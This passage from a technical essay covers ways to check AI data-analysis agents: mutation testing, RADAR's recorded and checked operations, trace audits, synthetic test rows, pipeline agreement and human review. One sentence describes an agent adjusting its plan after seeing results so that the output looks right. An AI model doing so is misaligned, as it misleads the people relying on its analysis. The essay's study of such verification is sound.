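A correct expected result is of little use if wrong code also produces it. In the DataFrame study, the program with the wrong list price also passed when the model regenerated it, because the task compared ratios and the test data gave both prices the same ratio. Suppose a customer buys three items at 10 each one year and three at 12 each the next. The unit price and the total, which goes from 30 to 36, both rise by 20%. If the customer instead buys five items in the second year, the total doubles to 60 while the unit price still rises by 20%, so the test can detect the error.

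Fixed test databases have the same weakness. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a question about how many male patients met certain conditions. One query counted patients and the other counted examinations, but both returned 2 on the benchmark's database. The researchers used a program that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. This check lowered the measured accuracy of ten query-writing systems by 11.3% to 14.2%. Not all of the rejected queries were wrong, since the reference query was often at fault or the question was ambiguous.

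Many of these accidental matches occur because the database contains no duplicate rows. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without a required DISTINCT, the SQL instruction to remove repeated rows, because the database happened to contain none. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a stricter measure that requires a query to match the reference on every one of several databases, which contain different unusual cases.

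### Measuring what a suite misses

A team can plant faults in a program as well as in data. This technique is mutation testing, and it gives a simple score:

mutation score = planted faults that make a test fail / all planted faults

Suppose the shop wants to leave out cancelled orders and keep orders with no status, and a correct program does this. The team makes five copies of the program and plants one fault in each. The first test uses three ordinary orders, one of them cancelled. The second adds an order from an unknown customer, one with no status and one worth 19.99. Both tests compare the whole output with an expected table that somebody worked out by hand.

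| Planted fault | Three ordinary orders | With three unusual orders added |
|---|---|---|
| Filters out "returned" instead of "cancelled" | detected | detected |
| Uses an inner join instead of a left join | missed | detected |
| Drops orders with no status | missed | detected |
| Cuts amounts to whole numbers | missed | detected |
| Strips the letter from customer numbers | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 20% | 80% |

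The missed fault shows that the second test needs an order from D17 and a customer C17. But the team can learn this only because it thought to plant that fault. Otherwise, the test would have scored 100% and still accepted orders matched to the wrong customer. If the agent also chooses the faults, it may overlook the same ones it overlooked when writing the tests.

Some planted faults have no effect. If the database guarantees that every order has a customer, an inner join and a left join return the same table, so no test can tell them apart. The team should leave such faults out of the score.

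The score can also mislead if the original program is wrong. Suppose the correct output has 1,000 rows, but the agent's program uses an inner join and its test requires 960. If the team changes the inner join to a left join, intending to plant a fault, it repairs the program instead. The test then fails on the correct output, and this counts as a success in the score. To avoid this, the team has to compare the original program's output on the test data with an independently calculated result before planting any faults.

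## Checking the agent's operations while it works

A finished table may no longer contain the evidence that it is wrong. When the shop's agent strips the letter from customer numbers, D17 and C17 both become 17, and the delivered table still passes the checks on uniqueness, missing orders and totals. Counting the distinct customer numbers before and after that operation can reveal the problem. If the count falls from 320 to 300, some numbers have merged. The drop doesn't prove an error, since D17 and C17 might be the same person, but the shop can then check whether they are.

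Inspecting operations also makes faults easier to locate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, point out that a visible error is often a late symptom of a mistake several steps earlier, and they recommend checking key steps before an error spreads. For example, if a join loses 40 of 1,000 orders and the agent then sums revenue by region, the result still has four rows, one for each region. Comparing the row counts before and after the join, 1,000 and 960, shows that the join lost the orders.

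A program can also check an operation's inputs before the operation runs. For example, a filter for the status "canceled" finds nothing if the shop writes "cancelled", and the program can detect this by looking up the values in the column.

### RADAR's recorded operations

Yan and colleagues built RADAR (September 2026), a program that carries out and records an agent's operations and checks some of them. They built it in response to their audit of DS-STAR, which they ran on 1,054 tasks from KramaBench, DABStep and DA-Code (a set of 500 data science tasks). Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 ended in a silent error.

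RADAR first profiles the available files and notes how much of each one it has read. It groups related files, such as one file per year, and gives the agent the whole group even if the preview shows rows from only some of them. This makes the agent less likely to overlook a file in the group.

The agent then works through eight types of operation. Two of them search for files and run shell commands. The other six are these:

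| Operation | What the agent declares | What RADAR records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | a file to load | origin, columns, row count and a preview |
| UnionScan | several files to stack | which file each row came from |
| Probe | a table and columns to inspect | value frequencies, ranges and share of missing values |
| Query | SQL, input tables and a name for the output | columns, row count and visible rows |
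| Python | code, inputs and output | values, printed output and details of files created |
| Answer | the result and its type | whether the type and any required files are right |

Because each operation names its inputs, RADAR can look up what it has already recorded about them. If a query joins two tables and calls the result T3, RADAR already has T3's columns and row count when a later query uses it.

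### When RADAR rejects an operation

RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has a complete list of the column's values and the filter value isn't on it. Let d be the number of distinct non-missing values in a text column, L the list of values that Probe returned, and τ the largest number of values that RADAR accepts for a complete list. The list is complete if

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

A complete list has no repeats and is as long as the number of distinct values. If a complete list contains only USA and Canada, RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the two values. If the agent has seen only a preview, RADAR lets the filter run, because "United States" may occur further down. Previews often miss rare values, so a rule based on them would reject many correct filters.

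The rule covers only equality conditions on text columns and tests only whether a value exists, so a filter for "returned" passes even if the shop asked for refused parcels.

RADAR requires a join to include either a pairing condition or an explicit statement that the agent wants every combination. On the task with the two top-five rankings, where the baseline agent had delivered 25 rows, RADAR rejected the merge before it ran, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. The rule applies only if both tables have more than one row, so an agent can still put a grand total beside every order. As described, the rule doesn't test whether a stated condition is right. A join on customer_id would pass even if the customers table listed some people twice.

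If a filter or join runs but returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values and keys involved and sends the agent a diagnosis along with the empty result. It doesn't reject the operation, because an empty result can be correct, for example if the shop had no refused parcels in May. A join that loses only some of its rows doesn't trigger this feedback.

In another of the paper's cases, an inner join dropped one year of data and still returned a plausible table. The baseline agent delivered that table. The agent working through RADAR inspected the data, saw in the recorded output that a year was missing, and repaired the join. This case is weaker evidence for automatic checks than the rankings case, because no rule had rejected anything and the repair depended on the agent looking in the right place.

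RADAR can also repair SQL that crashes. It discards any repair that uses different source tables from the original query, which prevents some repairs that remove the error but compute something different. It keeps both versions on record. RADAR skips a check if it can't analyse the SQL or lacks the necessary observations. The checks that run before an operation are also designed for SQL, so RADAR may record a pandas merge inside a Python operation without checking the join.

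### Transformation errors and scope errors

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model in both systems, the results over the 1,054 tasks were:

| Result | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

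The number of tasks with transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while the number with scope or selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161. Transformation errors account for roughly 82 of the 116 silent errors that disappeared.

The likely reason is that the data can contradict a bad transformation. A join without a pairing condition conflicts with the recorded row counts, and a mismatch between keys is visible in the keys. A wrong scope often doesn't conflict with anything in the data. Suppose the shop asks for last year's revenue and means its financial year, which starts in April. A filter for January to December uses dates that exist and returns plenty of rows, so every check passes. Only the instruction, or a document about the shop's accounts, can show that the period is wrong, and RADAR relies on the language model to interpret both.

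RADAR reduced silent errors mainly by producing more correct results, since it also withheld fewer results than DS-STAR. Of the results RADAR returned, 28% were still silent errors. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it omits errors in results that earned partial credit. Some of the 289 could also be correct results marked wrong because of a faulty reference.

Yan and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

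| Version | Silent errors | KramaBench score | DA-Code score | DABStep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADAR | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Without the initial exploration of file contents | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| Without checks, feedback and repair | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |

Without the initial exploration, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR. So giving the agent the right evidence at the start prevented more silent errors than checking its operations did, although the checks raised the DABStep score more. The experiment removed all the checks at once, so it doesn't show how much the filter rule, the join rule and the feedback on empty results each contributed.

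Even with its checks, RADAR cost less and ran faster than DS-STAR on the full KramaBench collection. It cost $1.16 in total and took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. When both systems received only the files they needed, their costs were almost equal, at $0.91 and $0.93, and RADAR was still much faster.

These results come from a preprint whose authors labelled the errors of both their own system and its competitor. They gave each run one main category, so a run with a wrong period and a bad join counts only once. RADAR also had the highest KramaBench score with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4.1-mini, but the count of silent errors over 1,054 tasks covers only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR scored lower than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy tasks (80.6% against 86.1%).

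### Auditing the computation behind an answer

RADAR checks operations against the data, while Dutta and Moharir propose checking them against a statement of what the agent intended to compute. Their criterion, Trace Integrity, applies to the trace, or record, of the computation behind an answer. The trace should state the operations explicitly, run, use columns that exist, and carry out what the user requested. It should also give the same result when rerun on the same data, support the final answer, and be open to inspection.

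The agent writes an execution contract. In one example, the question is which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The contract specifies the two tables, the join key (customer_id), the filters for active customers, trial accounts and dates, the grouping by region, and the formula (total revenue divided by the number of distinct customers). A program can then check whether the SQL excludes trial accounts and joins on customer_id.

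Their August 2026 experiment used the 100 database questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5, writing SQL directly, gave 20 answers that matched the reference. They also tried two other prompts, which asked for a short summary of the operations or a contract before the SQL:

| Prompt | Queries that ran | Right answers | Traces that passed | Right answers with a failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL directly | 84 | 20 | 39 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
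| Summary, then SQL | 83 | 22 | 43 | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Contract, then SQL | 82 | 24 | 40 | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The last column is their main measure. A query can omit the filter on trial accounts and still name the right region if those accounts happen not to change the ranking, but its answer may become wrong when the data change. The checker also rejects some valid queries that it can't recognise as equivalent to the reference, so these figures overstate how many right answers were lucky. They are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 32% to 77% for direct SQL and 26% to 67% with a contract, so the experiment doesn't show that contracts help.

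Traces that passed the audit were also only slightly more likely to come with a right answer. Across the three prompts, the answer was right for 31 of the 122 traces that passed (25%) and 35 of the 178 that failed (20%). Ambiguous questions and faulty references may explain some of the wrong answers with valid traces. Even so, the audit would be of little use to a team deciding which answers to trust.

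In the experiment, the checker compared each query with the operations in a reference query. A deployed agent would have no reference query, so the checker could compare its query only with the schema and the agent's own contract. If the agent overlooked trial accounts in both the contract and the query, the checker would find no mismatch between them.

Dutta and Moharir also advise agents to commit to a plan before seeing any data values, because an agent that sees the result first can adjust its plan to make the result look right. They didn't test this advice. RADAR's filter rule requires those values, but an agent can follow both approaches. For example, it can commit to excluding cancelled orders, then look up how the shop spells "cancelled" and record the lookup. Dutta and Moharir allow such exceptions for tasks like profiling and removing duplicates, which make up much of data cleaning.

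### Small synthetic inputs

An agent can also test its operations on a few made-up rows whose correct result is easy to work out. Li and colleagues describe a system in which a language model generates a small table that imitates the real columns, value ranges and unusual cases. The system runs the pipeline on this table and compares the output with an expected result. Either the model derives that result by interpreting the request step by step, or a person provides it.

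As with other tests, the rows have to separate right from wrong. Suppose the shop wants a list of customers who have spent at least 100, but the agent's filter keeps those who have spent more than 100:

| Customer | Spent | At least 100 | More than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C04 | 60 | no | no |
| C17 | 100 | yes | no |
| C23 | 140 | yes | yes |

Without C17, both filters return the same customer. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, developed a way to find such rows automatically. Their program makes small changes to a reference query, such as replacing "at least" with "more than", changing 34 to 33 or dropping a condition. It then generates random databases that include the query's constants and nearby values, and keeps a database if a changed query and the original return different results on it. For the Spider benchmark, the program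 produced an average of 94 changed queries per reference. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of them from the original, while 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%.

A deployed agent has no reference query, but it could use the same method to compare two versions of its own query. The method can find a case where the two give different results. It doesn't show which version is right, but the agent can then ask the shop whether a customer who spent exactly 100 belongs on the list. Such cases are usually small enough for a person to read. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) reports that a few rows are enough to explain the mistakes in most wrong queries, and gives an example with 11 rows.

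A language model that supplies the expected result may repeat the agent's misreading, as model-written tests can. Synthetic rows may also be unrealistic. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that matched the reference on a benchmark's standard database but not on a suite of synthetic ones. An AI reviewer found a real error in only 26% of these answers and attributed most of the other mismatches to vague questions, unrealistic synthetic data or faulty reference queries. Among answers that passed the synthetic suite, two SQL experts judged 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for another.

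### Agreement between pipelines

Li and colleagues' system compares the pipelines it generates for one request by counting how many of them produced each result. Each pipeline then gets a score:

coverage score = sum of these counts over all the results that the pipeline produced

The pipeline with the highest score is selected. If each row counts as a result, this rule favours pipelines that return too many rows. Suppose two pipelines correctly leave out 60 cancelled orders and return 940 rows, while a third omits the filter and returns all 1,000. All three pipelines return the 940 valid rows, so each of those rows adds 3 points, and the correct pipelines score 940 × 3 = 2,820. The faulty one gets another point for each cancelled order, scores 2,820 + 60 = 2,880 and is selected, even though the other two return the same rows. Comparing whole tables avoids this problem.

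Li and colleagues report that removing all the feedback from their system lowered its accuracy, especially on complex questions. They didn't test agreement or synthetic data separately, so the benefit of each is unknown.

Agreement between pipelines is strong evidence that a result is correct only if the pipelines make different mistakes. If three pipelines are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of tasks. But if three quarters of each pipeline's errors come from a shared misreading, they agree on a wrong result in at least 15% of tasks.

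*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. It didn't test data pipelines. The evidence on database queries is more encouraging. In *SALUS* (2026), four agents wrote queries separately, and each pair disagreed on 30% to 37% of the tasks, so they were far from identical. This doesn't show how often they were wrong together.

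Liu and colleagues tested agreement within a single model. For each question, they generated 50 queries, grouped those that returned the same result, and let the system answer only if the largest group was big enough. They set this threshold to limit wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. According to the SQL experts, the system answered 20.0% of questions incorrectly with one model and 17.2% with another. Part of the gap arose because they had set the threshold using a single database, on which some wrong answers counted as correct.

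Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes how two methods in his pipeline shared a misreading. The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. A Python program and a set of database queries each calculated seven counts, and the pipeline would publish them only if the two methods agreed. They agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. Both methods gave 932, and a later review gave 220.

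Both methods used the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". In one catalogue, however, a code such as "docked" marks only the end of a flight phase. One catalogue ended its record for Gemini 8 when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the other recorded the landing. The pipeline counted this as a contradiction, although both entries were right.

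Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to calculate the count. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written from prompts that included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. This shows that asking for an independent check isn't enough if the checker starts from the agent's code. It doesn't measure how often pipelines share a misreading when each model sees only the user's request.

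Going back to the source worked better. A rule that every status code must have an assigned meaning exposed nine codes that the pipeline had never classified. Comparing the catalogue's list of files with the files loaded revealed a missing file, which had made 278 objects look absent. But after Rovai's first correction lowered the count from 932 to 261, 42 of those 261 were still false contradictions, because he had classified exploded and collided objects as destroyed although some had later phases in orbit. The rule missed this error because it checked only that every code had a meaning, and two of the meanings were wrong. The study covers one pipeline and one kind of defect.

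### Questions for a person who knows the data

A program can report that 320 customer numbers became 300, but someone who knows the two businesses has to decide whether D17 and C17 are the same customer. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes a system for scientific agents, makes a similar distinction. Software can check whether a workflow fits its schema and follows its procedure, but judging whether the evidence answers the research question takes knowledge of the field.

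Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten scientists use an agent, Claude Science, on their own tissue data. All ten checked its work by inspecting images and drawing on what they knew about the tissue. Eight had difficulty following what the agent was doing. Four opened the data in a separate image viewer, and one of them took 24 minutes to get a working view after the first failed attempt. The study doesn't measure how many errors the scientists missed, but it shows that reviewers need easy access to the source data as well as the result.

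A complete log of the agent's steps may not help the people checking its work much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. People who had a step-by-step log found it long and tedious, and they missed small errors that changed the result. In a task comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies were small and looked at a different kind of work from data cleaning, but they give a reason not to treat a person's approval as proof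 that the output is correct.

The person's task is easier if the agent turns its record into a few specific questions. For the shop, the record could look like this:

| Operation | Rows before and after | Observation | Question for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the June export | 1,000 in the file, 1,000 loaded | no rows set aside | Is this the right export? |
| Strip the letter from customer numbers | 1,000 and 1,000 | 320 distinct numbers became 300 | Are D17 and C17 the same customer? |
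| Leave out cancelled orders | 1,000 and 940 | 25 orders without a status remain | Do these 25 belong in the table? |
| Attach the region | 940 and 940 | the agent used each customer's current region | Should it be the region on the day of the order? |

Each line should link to the affected rows so the shop can look at D17's orders without reading the code. The shop may also notice that the agent should have asked a different question, which is harder if the record contains only the questions the agent did ask. A reviewer should therefore also open a few source rows that the agent didn't select.

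The shop needs more than this table to rerun the work. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the earth sciences, recommends keeping the identifiers and versions of the data, the software environment, the generated code, and a log of every tool the agent used. The version of the customers table matters here because a rerun after C17 has moved will produce a different region.

The record's structure also matters. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that raw logs are long and obscure which step used which earlier output, and proposes a graph that connects each operation to its inputs and outputs. In an example from *LEDGER* (2026), a reviewer can use such a graph to trace a finding about air quality back through a plot and tables to the sensor data. Structure also seems to help automated reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test by its own developers in which AI auditors checked 50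 claims from each of three research agents. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two agents.

An automated reviewer can reduce the work left for people. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI agents. A cautious checker could trace 23% of the claims to their source with a precision of more than 90%. The paper recommends sending the rest to a person instead of rejecting them, because most were traceable too. It also recommends that agents insert numbers directly from result files, since a number that appears only in the text can't be traced. But a traceable number can still be wrong. For example, a regional total that includes orders matched to the wrong customer still comes from a real file and a real query, so a reviewer who checks only its source will approve it.
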